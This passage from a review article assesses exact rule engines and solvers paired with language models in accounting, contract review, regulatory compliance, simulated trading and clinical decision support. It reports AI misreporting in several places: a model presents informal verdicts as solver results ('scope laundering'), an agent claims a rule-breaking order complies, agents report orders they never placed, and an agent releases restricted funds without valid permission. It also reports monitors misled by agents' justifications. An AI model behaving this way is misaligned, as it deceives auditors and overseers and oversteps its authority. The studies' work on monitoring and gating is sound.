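| A total does not equal its parts | whenever the parts are on record |
| Someone adds thousands of dollars to single dollars | when each number carries its unit |
| A December delivery appears in January's costs | when the delivery date is on record |
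| A fee is in the wrong account | when the facts that determine the right account are on record |
| An invoice is missing from the ledger | when another record, such as an order or a bank payment, mentions it |

A reasoning engine could still have helped the law firm. Suppose a rule states that fees for outside lawyers are an advance if the client has agreed to repay them and an expense if not. If the engine had no fact about the agreement, it would return "undetermined", and the agent or an accountant could then look for the missing fact. Standard Prolog would instead treat the missing fact as false and classify the fees as an expense, as the firm did.

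The rules also have to include the company's own accounting choices. *FinBalance* (2026), another bookkeeping test, fixes the list of accounts, the accounting policies and the tax assumptions in advance, because otherwise the same documents could have more than one correct set of entries. Companies often leave some of these choices to an experienced bookkeeper, who would have to write them down before an engine could apply them.

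Even a complete set of rules depends on someone identifying the documents correctly. In another task, a charity held $15,000 that it could not spend without the donor's written permission. Claude Fable 5 treated a report by the charity's own program director as the donor's permission and released the money. A gate that requires the donor's permission would have stopped this only if someone other than the agent had to record that permission.

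## What the evidence shows in compliance and contract review

Questions about contracts and regulations usually call for a verdict on whether a clause forbids something or a company broke the law, whereas many tax questions call for a number. The documents also leave much for readers to fill in. People do this without noticing, but an exact engine can use only what someone has written down. Test results in this field therefore depend heavily on how researchers treat unstated assumptions.

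### Confidentiality agreements under strict logic

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answering with formal logic on ContractNLI, a public collection drawn from 607 real confidentiality agreements. Each item pairs a passage with a statement, such as that the recipient may keep some of the information after returning the rest. The task is to decide whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined.

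ContractNLI's labels reflect how a reader would normally interpret the contract. Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by hand (400 items according to their text, 500 according to a table), using the strict definition of entailment that a solver applies. They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "undetermined". Some of this shift reflects a change in what the third label means. It is usually called "NotMentioned", as in the instructions printed in *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), but a contract can mention a subject without settling it.

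After adding altered statements that supply a missing assumption, the team had 610 items. They tested five language models in four ways:

- Simple answering: the model reads the labelling guidelines and gives a label.
- Structured answering: the model reads the longer instructions for formalization but still gives a label directly.
- Own formalization: the model translates the passage and the statement into logic and works out the label from its translation.
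- Solver: Z3, a widely used SMT solver, works out the label from the model's translation.

| Right labels | Simple answering | Structured answering | Own formalization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
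| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver beat simple answering only with Claude, the newest of the five models. With DeepSeek and Llama, it scored below the 48% that a system would get by always choosing the most common label. The labels and the solver define entailment the same way, so the poor results come mainly from bad translations.

Some translations never ran. Wang and colleagues returned faulty code to the model up to three times, then marked it invalid if it still failed. This left 23.6% of DeepSeek's items invalid and none of Claude's. A working system would abstain on these items, but the accuracy figures count them as wrong. Excluding them raises the solver's accuracy with DeepSeek to about 59%, still below simple answering.

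Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Suppose a company asks whether a supplier's contract forbids the supplier to share its data. If the system wrongly answers yes, the company relies on protection it doesn't have. If the system wrongly answers "undetermined", a lawyer reads a clause that needed no reading. The solver made far fewer mistakes of the dangerous kind and more of the harmless kind, as these shares of all items show:

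| | Undetermined, labelled entailed: simple | Undetermined, labelled entailed: solver | Entailed, labelled undetermined: simple | Entailed, labelled undetermined: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

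The solver's error figures for Claude may be too low. The published breakdown of its errors adds up to 12.0% of items, but an accuracy of 74.5% implies errors on 25.5%. Even if every missing error were an unsupported "entailed" answer, the share of such answers would be 17.4%, below the 20.3% for simple answering. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the share is lower with the solver, but how much lower is uncertain.

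### Formal results that no solver produced

Claude's best score came from reasoning over its own formulas without running the solver, but leaving the solver out creates a serious problem that Wang and colleagues call scope laundering. The model was supposed to get its label by running the solver. Instead it reasoned informally and presented the label as the result of formal reasoning, when running the solver on the same formulas gives "undetermined". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid programs are excluded. This differs from the earlier tests of the narration gap, in which models had a genuine verdict and misreported it.

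A label that Claude reached by its own reasoning but attributed to the solver can still be right. Claude's reasoning matched the reference labels more often than the solver did, so it must sometimes have reached the right label despite a bad translation into formulas. But the stored record would then contain a conclusion that does not follow from its formulas, and an auditor who reran the solver would get a different result. Having an ordinary program run the solver and save its output would fix this.

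The opposite mistake was rarer. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, the solver drew a correct conclusion that the model missed when given the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this implicit constraint blindness. For example, a formula might state that the recipient must return every copy by a certain deadline, and a model might account for the deadline but not for "every".

The third category, program synthesis failure, covers code that a solver cannot run or that misuses the solver's notation. Typical errors include mixing two programming notations and comparing values of different types. These errors at least tend to be visible, because the program stops.

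Invented content is harder to notice. One passage required either party to return all materials on request. The formalization added permissions and a clause about obligations that continue after the agreement ends, neither of which is in the passage.

### An assumption that the contract leaves out

One agreement in the collection lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". Most lawyers would probably infer that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. The original label was based on ordinary interpretation, but under strict logic the inference is "undetermined".

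Suppose the agreement states one purpose, the evaluation of a merger. During the talks, one company gives the other its customer list so that they can plan a joint advertising campaign, and the other company uses it for that campaign. It has kept to the clause, but it has used the information for a purpose that the agreement does not state. The reasoning lacks a step:

- Clause: if the recipient uses information for a purpose, a party disclosed the information for that purpose.
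- Missing assumption: if a party disclosed information for a purpose, the agreement states that purpose.
- Conclusion: if the recipient uses information for a purpose, the agreement states that purpose.

One objection is that the solver is too strict for legal practice, and another item strengthens it. The agreement covers all information, in whatever way or form it is disclosed, and the statement to be judged is that confidential information may include spoken information. The annotators chose "undetermined" because the passage does not establish that speech is a way of disclosing information. Few lawyers would want a tool that prompts them about this.

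The annotators also made some assumptions. In another item, they treated "Recipient" and "Receiving Party" as the same company, although no sentence in the contract equated them. Somebody has to judge which assumptions are too obvious to write down. The two annotators disagreed on 19% of labels, mostly over whether a passage entailed a statement or left it undetermined, and a logician settled these cases.

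The other response is that the solver exposes assumptions that someone should approve. The customer list is the kind of case that ends in a dispute, and a model that answers "yes" gives no warning. When the result is "undetermined", Wang and colleagues propose having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, for a lawyer to accept or reject. They have not tested this. The system would also need a list of sensible candidate assumptions, perhaps from a language model, because otherwise the smallest assumption that proves a statement is the statement itself.

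The better response depends on the assumption. Speech is a way of disclosing information under practically every contract, so a lawyer can approve that assumption once and the engine can reuse it thousands of times. Agreements differ in whether they state every purpose of disclosure, so somebody has to check each one. A strict engine would therefore be most annoying in its first weeks, and most of the questions left after that would be worth a lawyer's time.

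### What counts as a correct verdict

Unstated assumptions matter in regulation too. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2025) used a language model to translate 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, along with the relevant laws, into conditions for an SMT solver. In one case, an insurer's capital was about 111% of its risk-based capital, which put it at level 3 under the law (between 50% and 150%). At that level, the study's formulas require the insurer to submit and carry out an improvement plan, remove a responsible person and obtain an approval concerning its assets. The insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out. The solver found these facts inconsistent with "no penalty", which agrees with the Commission's decision.

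The solver then searched for the smallest change in the facts that would remove the penalty. Its answer was that the insurer should carry out the plan. Under the study's formulas, carrying out the plan is not enough, because level 3 also requires the other two measures. The listed facts mention neither, and the solver can give an unmentioned fact any value that helps remove the penalty. The advice is therefore right only if the insurer had already taken both measures, which nobody had established.

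The most useful result in the study is that 86.2% of the translations were correct at the first attempt, because people checked them against the cases. The more striking result, 100% for the hybrid against 33.3% for the language model alone, is less useful because the researchers defined the correct answer as the solver's own verdict. The hybrid therefore could not score below 100%, even where its translation of the law was wrong. The question was whether any change in the facts could remove the penalty. It could in 63 of the 87 cases, and the researchers had added a contradictory condition to the other 24. The model alone answered "impossible" 66 times, while answering "possible" every time would have matched the solver in 63 cases.

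Hsia and colleagues also report that the solver lists violations in 0.021 seconds, compared with 7.01 seconds for the language model. The solver's time excludes the 36.85 seconds the model needs to write the conditions, so the hybrid is slower for a case checked only once. Every case had ended in a penalty, and when the solver found no violation, the system revised the conditions until the solver found one. That may be acceptable for reconstructing past decisions, but the results don't show how often the system would report violations by a company that had obeyed the law.

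**Regulations as executable code.** *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) used a more independent standard, counting a verdict as correct if it named an article that the case's label listed as violated. The labels for South Korea's privacy law came from 406 decisions by the country's privacy commission. The labels for the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, came from an existing collection of court cases, privacy policies and invented examples.

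GPT-5 turned each provision into a short program that defines when the provision applies, what counts as compliance and any effect on other provisions. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered factual questions about who did what, when and where, and the program computed the verdict from the answers. In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of facial images in June 2020 and disclosed the details in October 2021. A language model judged that the disclosure satisfied the law, but the answer to the question about timing showed that it was 16 months late.

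The table compares this system with the same small model answering directly. The shares of correct accusations are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

| Law | Direct answering: violations found | Direct answering: accusations that were correct | Code: violations found | Code: accusations that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 96% | 30% | 85% | 98% |
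| GDPR | 73% | 31% | 75% | 52% |
| Korean privacy law | 88% | 18% | 80% | 42% |

Code mainly reduced false accusations. Under two of the three laws, it found fewer of the violations than direct answering did. More than half of its accusations under the Korean law were still wrong. It also did better than four other methods that use structured versions of the rules. On the Korean cases, its F1 score was 55.3, compared with 43.0 for the next best method, which translates regulations into logic.

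A small model answering directly is a weak baseline, especially when GPT-5 wrote the system's code. In two further tests, Kim and colleagues compared the system with GPT-5 answering directly. The system scored 92.0% against GPT-5's 90.7% on US telemarketing rules, and 82.7% against 78.8% on true-or-false tax questions from SARA. GPT-5 Mini scored 81.3% on the tax questions, a difference from the system's score that is well within the system's variation between runs. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 44.6% on the telemarketing rules and 40.3% on the tax questions. The clearest benefit of the code is therefore that a small model can do nearly as well as a large one, or slightly better, once the large one has written the rules.

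Kim and colleagues treat a missing fact as no violation, because an authority has to prove its case. An internal auditor often needs the opposite default, because a missing document, such as a consent form in a hospital's file, may itself be the violation. The system lists the questions it could not answer, so an auditor could send those to a person. But it cannot distinguish between a fact that was missing from the file and one that the small model failed to find.

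The Korean cases were also easier than raw files, because GPT-5 had summarized them from finished decisions with the main legal points in view. Repeated model review improved the code for up to about ten rounds, but by round 14 the F1 score had fallen by 12.7 points on the GDPR and 16.3 points on the Korean law. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this review can certify that a program is well formed, but not that it keeps the law's meaning.

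### One statute and three prompts

Sometimes a law does not specify which of two calculations applies. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines one such gap in Section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, the rule on home sales that Catala's designers used as an example. The legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified the gap. People who have to sell early, for instance because of a new job, can exclude a reduced amount of the gain from their income. The statute reduces the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but does not settle which applies when only one spouse meets the two-year conditions.

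Suppose the husband meets them and the wife has lived in the house for 12 months. The two readings give different limits:

- Separate limits: $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000.
- Joint limit: 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000.

Tax regulations have since adopted the first reading. The researchers tested whether GPT-4o could find the inconsistency in the statute itself. They ran three prompts once each. In the first they asked for any inconsistency, in the second they hinted at two conflicting rules, and in the third they quoted "whichever is applicable" and suggested that it was inconsistent. GPT-4o found the inconsistency only with the third prompt. Adding Prolog rules to the prompts produced the same result, one success in three.

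The paper reports this as 33% accuracy, based on one person's scoring of the answers. The three prompts were not random trials of the same task, because the successful one pointed to the answer. Even if they had been, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, in those runs, GPT-4o recognized the problem when someone pointed it out and missed it otherwise. It cannot support a detection rate or a claim about newer models.

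The Prolog program's "100% success rate" warrants the same caution. The first version contained only one of the two readings, so it could not find a conflict between them. After GPT-5 compared it with Lawsky's published model of the same flaw, the team corrected this and three other errors, which put into the program the inconsistency it was supposed to find.

The program was still useful for working out the consequences of the two readings. When the team varied only the time since one spouse had last used the exclusion, the readings gave different limits at 1 to 23 months and the same limit from 24 months on. A legislative drafter who already suspects that a phrase has two meanings could use such a program to find out whom the difference affects and by how much.

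### Exact trading rules and current models

Rules are easier for an engine to check when they need no interpretation. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models $100,000 each in a simulated stock market with exact limits on price movements, borrowing and the like, and a gate checked every order. In the main tests, in late September 2026, the gate rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, and each of those counted as zero rejections, which lowered its figure.

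In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly noted that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but still tried to sell at that price and wrote that the order complied with every rule. The gate blocked the sale.

Luo and colleagues then asked four models to judge 256 recorded orders, half of which the gate had rejected. Given the rules and the account, the models approved between 6% and 20% of the rejected orders. Claude Fable approved 6.2%, but 14.8% when it could also read the trader's explanation. Instructing it to explicitly check each point reduced this rate to 1.6%. The other three models' rates changed much less. A monitor that reads an agent's justification may be easier to mislead than one that sees only the action. The gate could not be wrong in this test, because its decisions defined the right answers.

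Exact rules had no such advantage in detecting market manipulation, such as placing large orders and cancelling them to move the price. A detector with hand-written thresholds had an F1 score of 70.0, while the two best language models scored 70.9 and 70.0. A simple statistical classifier trained on 900 labelled examples scored 89.2. For suspicious patterns without a sharp definition, a bank may do better by training a classifier on labelled examples than by adding rules or using a larger language model.

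### Results from actual use

A limited search in December 2026 found no deployment of such a hybrid in lending, anti-money-laundering or insurance with outcomes measured by anyone other than the vendor or the company using it. In the nearest lending example, PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that AI agents cut the bank's compliance reviews for small-business loans from 8–10 hours to under one hour. That figure measures speed, not whether the faster reviews missed more problems.

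*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) tested a rule engine on internal company data from health insurance, but not in deployment. A language model wrote the rules, and the engine applied them to check whether seven health plans covered 814 medical procedures. The engine's results matched human decisions 87% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 reading the whole plan. One of the three researchers works at Optum AI, part of a large health services company.

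But GPT-4.1 and two other models scored 92% to 94% when they received only the relevant passages, as the rule-writing model had. Finding the right passage helped more than the engine did. In about three-quarters of the engine's errors, the generated rule left out a relevant property of the procedure.

The engine cost $22 to run for 11,000 procedures, compared with at least $4,840 for the language models, but the real gap is probably smaller. At the prices Pokharel and colleagues list, the cheapest model's 44 cents per procedure would buy more than 200,000 words or word parts, far more than a few passages and a short answer require. The researchers intend the system to support human reviewers, who make the final decision.

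Anti-money-laundering projects differ on where exact checks belong. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) describes a prototype for checking customers and investigating alerts, and concludes that deterministic checks should run before the agents do. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts reports of suspicious transactions for the authorities. Another AI agent checks these drafts for accuracy and completeness, so the check has the same weakness as any judgment by a language model.

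## What the evidence shows in clinical decision support

Hospitals have applied exact rules to live decisions for decades, so medicine has a long record of how people respond to such rules in daily work, which tax and compliance mostly lack. When a doctor orders a drug, the ordering software compares it with the patient's other drugs, allergies and lab results and displays an alert if a rule applies. Other rules check doses or remind staff that a test is due. Hospitals call this clinical decision support, and most of these rules run without a language model.

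### Languages for clinical rules

Arden Syntax, which dates from 1989, puts each clinical decision in a separate module. A module specifies the event that starts it, the data it needs, a condition and an action. For example, a module could start whenever the lab reports a potassium result, and alert the doctor if the result is low and the patient takes digoxin, a heart drug that low potassium makes more dangerous. The condition can be the same everywhere, but each hospital stores potassium results under its own names. A hospital that borrows a module therefore has to rewrite the instructions for fetching data, which authors put in curly braces.

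Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a newer standard, eases this problem by using shared formats for patient records. It also supports units, so an author can write a potassium limit as `3.5 'mmol/L'` instead of just `3.5`.

Both languages use the value null for missing information. If nobody has measured the potassium, comparing it with 3.5 gives null, which is neither true nor false. An "if … then … else" statement takes the "else" branch when its condition is null, so the rule "if potassium is below 3.5, warn the doctor, else report no problem" will report no problem for a patient nobody has tested. To prevent this, the rule's author has to write a separate branch for missing results.

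### What alerts achieve and why doctors override them

Estimates of the benefit vary widely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% among hospital inpatients. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which rule-based support improved prescribing behavior by 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.2%). The two figures measure different outcomes, but the smaller one is the better guide for a hospital planning a new system because it is a pooled estimate from many trials rather than the best result.

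Doctors also override up to 95% of alerts, according to Ong and colleagues. For drug interaction alerts, *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports an override rate of up to 90% and attributes it to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases.

How often an alert stops a prescription depends heavily on how hard it is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives figures for three levels of alert at one specialty hospital:

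| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of all alerts and had almost no effect. The study recommends the mandatory alert level for drugs a patient must not have and reminders for low-risk problems.

An override can also be a sound decision. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. For all other patients, the published counts imply they overrode only 37 of 949, or 4%. Doctors probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate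 it again. That isn't always true, but doctors seem to have found prior use decisive, and the alert rule didn't include it.

In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists rated most of another hospital system's alerts as correct in content but many as irrelevant to the patient. An alert may be irrelevant because the doctor already knows about the problem or has good reason to accept the risk. Irrelevant alerts also do harm, because clinicians who dismiss alerts all day start dismissing the important ones out of habit.

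### A dose that depends on the kidneys

Exact rules suit dosing well because drug labels state many limits as numbers and busy prescribers overlook them. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* cites reviews in which 13% to 37% of prescriptions for direct oral anticoagulants, a group of blood thinners, had an inappropriate dose. Prescribers had often not accounted properly for the patient's age, weight or kidney function.

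The painkiller tramadol makes a simple example. The US label for immediate-release tablets allows most adults up to 400 mg a day. If the patient's creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 mL per minute, the label recommends 12 hours between doses and at most 200 mg a day. In an SMT solver's notation, the rule is

`(=> (< clearance 30) (and (>= hoursBetweenDoses 12) (<= dailyDoseMg 200)))`

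Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. For a man, the usual formula is

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL).

Suppose a 70-year-old man weighs 72 kg, and his doctor orders 100 mg of tramadol every six hours. The latest creatinine value in his record is 1.0, so the engine calculates a clearance of 70. The special limit does not apply and 400 mg a day is within the general limit, so the engine allows the order.

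Every step is correct, but the blood test is nine months old. The man's kidneys have deteriorated since, and a test today would show a creatinine of 2.6 and a clearance of about 27. He is about to get twice the recommended daily maximum. The engine can catch this only if it also has rules about the value itself.

| Check | What the hospital requires | What the check would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Date | the lab took the sample within the past seven days | the nine-month-old result |
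| Unit | every number carries its unit, and the program converts it | a weight in pounds that the program would treat as kilograms |
| Source | the value comes from the lab's system, under this patient's number | a value that a language model copied from an old letter, or another patient's result |

If a value fails a check, the system should discard it and treat the clearance as unknown. The engine then cannot establish that the dose is allowed, and the system requests a new blood test.

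The unit check matters because a wrong unit can produce a believable result. The man weighs about 159 pounds. If the program reads this as 159 kg, today's creatinine gives a clearance of about 59, which is ordinary for a man of his age and well above the limit.

Clinicians at the hospital have to choose the seven-day limit, since the label doesn't give one. A single limit will not suit every patient. A month-old result may be recent enough for a healthy outpatient, while a day-old result may be too old for someone in intensive care. The formula also assumes a steady creatinine level, so it overestimates clearance when the kidneys are failing quickly. Another rule could compare the last two results and pass the case to a clinician if they differ sharply.

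An engine also stops warning when the condition no longer holds, which is hard for language models. According to *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), models apply safety rules more reliably than they withdraw them. In one example, the rule called for less tramadol in older adults with a clearance below 30, but it did not apply because the patient had only moderate kidney impairment. The medical model Lingshu-32B first answered correctly that none of the listed painkillers needed a lower dose, then changed its answer to tramadol, citing a general concern about the drug building up. Unnecessary warnings like this would add to those that doctors already ignore.

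### Calculators and formalized guidelines

A medical calculator is about the simplest rule program a language model can use. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reviews an experiment by Goodell and colleagues in which calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents built on Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for those built on GPT models. It also reports that AgentMD, a system that finds and applies published risk calculators, answered 87.7% of test questions correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. The models tested are old, and newer ones calculate much better without help.

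Calculation is only part of the task. In *From Scores to Steps* (2025), running code removed about 83% of arithmetic errors, but models also took the wrong value from the record or misinterpreted the clinical situation. A model or clinician must also choose the right calculator. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice with 100 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o1 chose correctly on 66.0%, while two people averaged 79.5%.

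*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same clinical guidelines. In the first, the language model read the guideline and the case and decided. In the second, the model extracted the patient's details, a rule program followed the guideline's branches, and the model wrote the final answer. The table shows the share of answers that matched the reference.

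| Test | Language model | Model alone | Model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the guideline's conclusion (7,458 cases) | Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 96.3% |
| Reach the guideline's conclusion (7,458 cases) | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 92.2% |
| Choose among listed options (7,747 questions) | Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| Choose among listed options (7,747 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 69.3% |

The rules helped much less with the multiple-choice questions, where a guideline often leaves several options open and the language model has to pick one.

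In a third test, with 1,000 lung cancer cases, changing only the input to the rules greatly changed the results. With structured facts and a separate step to work out the cancer's stage, the rules selected the same treatment scenario as the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases. With a free-text summary and a stage guessed by the model, they did so in 24.7%. Even the full system got the exact stage right in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and language.

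When the rules and the language model received identical facts and the correct stage, the rules matched the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the model with the best of several prompts. The gap is large, but the language models tested were small. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rule programs but did not test how well those two models would apply the guidelines themselves. The cases were written records, and the scores measure agreement with reference answers, so they do not distinguish dangerous mistakes from harmless ones.

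Language models can supply much better facts when the task is narrow. *Who labels best?* compares ways of extracting findings from CT reports on blood clots in the lungs. Fixed rules alone had an F1 score of 0.81. When language models handled the items on which the rules failed, the score rose to 0.99, compared with 0.92 for radiologists. A hospital considering a hybrid system should therefore test separately how well it extracts each kind of fact the hospital needs.

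### Checking an agent's orders

Agents that place orders raise a different problem, because a run can end with a reassuring message even though the agent skipped a safety step. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested whether a rule checker and six open language models could find errors in runs from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system with 100 anonymized patients. She planted one error in each of 416 copies of correct runs. In the table, the models' figure is the share of errors that a majority of them flagged.

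| Planted error | Runs | Rule checker | Majority of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts the lab result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Agent skipped the required lab check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Agent misreported a value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Agent reported an order it never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
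| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the models caught 97%, because they missed different errors. The checker had no rule for detecting wrong codes, but the models, which were given the whole run, caught all of them. The models did worst on misreported values, which a program can detect by comparing two numbers. In a sample of explanations for runs they had passed, some models wrote that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

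Letting the models see the actual responses from the record system greatly improved detection, but adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at spotting misreported values. This fits the result from simulated stock trading, where a model that read the trader's explanation approved more forbidden orders.

Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on medical material, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version caught all of them. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports on a separate study in which general models such as Claude and Gemini also did better than dedicated medical tools.

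The 97% figure shows that the two kinds of check complement each other, but gives little indication of the burden of using them in practice. Ghafouri used only correct runs that had already passed the rule checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on them. The models raised false alarms on between 1% and 14% of correct runs. If one run in a hundred were faulty, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would identify real faults. Ghafouri also assigned the levels of harm by fixed rules, without review by clinicians.

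### What a physician found in answers that passed

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a system that passes a language model's advice through five rule-based gates. The gates check things like the format, missing items and whether the model exceeded its authority. If an answer fails, the system tries to repair it. If the repair fails, the system either hands the case to a clinician or, in a second version of the test, lets the answer through. A physician read some of the results.

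The largest test used 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Without the gates, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules in 24.9% of its answers. With the gates but no handoff, 2.4% of answers broke a rule. With both the gates and the option of a handoff, no rule-breaking answer reached the user, and the system delivered 98% of answers.

How often the system abstained depended on the model. In a smaller test, it delivered over 99% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers but fewer than half of Qwen 2.5 7B's, leaving the rest for clinicians. Without this handoff, 44% to 50% of Qwen's answers still broke the rules, because many were too badly formed for the system to repair.

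These rates count violations of the rules that the gates enforce, so a figure near zero is not surprising. A more informative test had an emergency physician review 50 results from the 70B model without knowing what the gates had decided. Of the 30 answers that had passed, the physician judged 5 potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically. The 5 included a misread lab result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, none of which broke a rule. Because the sample is small, the true share of passed answers that are potentially harmful could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

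The physician found no harm in the 20 results that the gates had stopped, but all of them lacked critical information. Before the review, the system had replaced the original advice in these results with a message telling the user to consult a provider. The review therefore can't show how many harmful answers were blocked, or whether the gates would have made patients safer overall. It does show that a hospital can't treat passing such gates as clinical approval.

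### The case for language models without an engine

Microsoft's diagnostic system has some of the most striking results for language models. It uses several AI roles to imitate a panel of doctors and chooses questions and tests step by step. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives its accuracy as 83%. These results come from simulations, but no rule base covers nearly as wide a range of illnesses.

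The best evidence from real patients comes from a 2025 trial in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The officers, who have three years of training, saw 9,691 patients in the trial. The tool read their notes and displayed a red alert when it found a serious problem.

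Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool in a sample of 2,000 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better records and fewer errors found on review don't necessarily mean more patients recover, particularly when most would have recovered anyway.

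Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts in the trial. They rated about 92% as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts judged most of the officers' responses unjustified. Replacing rules with a language model may produce more relevant alerts, but clinicians may still not act on them.

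An experiment by Ong and colleagues suggests how to divide the work between language models and exact rules. Pharmacists looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 written vignettes, with and without advice from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found 61% of the errors with the model and 46% without it, but the differences between the ways of working were not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone caught 52% and the pharmacists caught 66% with its help. For inappropriate dosing, however, the pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% to 43% with the model's advice. Exact rules are most useful for checking doses, but the study did not include a rule-based system because these systems differ so much between hospitals.

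None of these studies tested whether adding a reasoning engine would have improved the result. Agweyu and colleagues note that earlier rule-based tools in poorer countries helped staff follow protocols, but rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinical routines limited their effect. A language model that reads the notes as they are avoids much of that data entry.

### Where clinical rules fit poorly

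Most guidelines cover one illness at a time, but many patients have several. If a patient has both asthma and cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), a cirrhosis guideline may recommend a beta-blocker such as propranolol to prevent internal bleeding from swollen veins, while an asthma rule forbids the drug because it can narrow the airways. The reasoning engine's builder can rank the asthma rule higher, because doctors can instead prevent the bleeding by tying off the veins.

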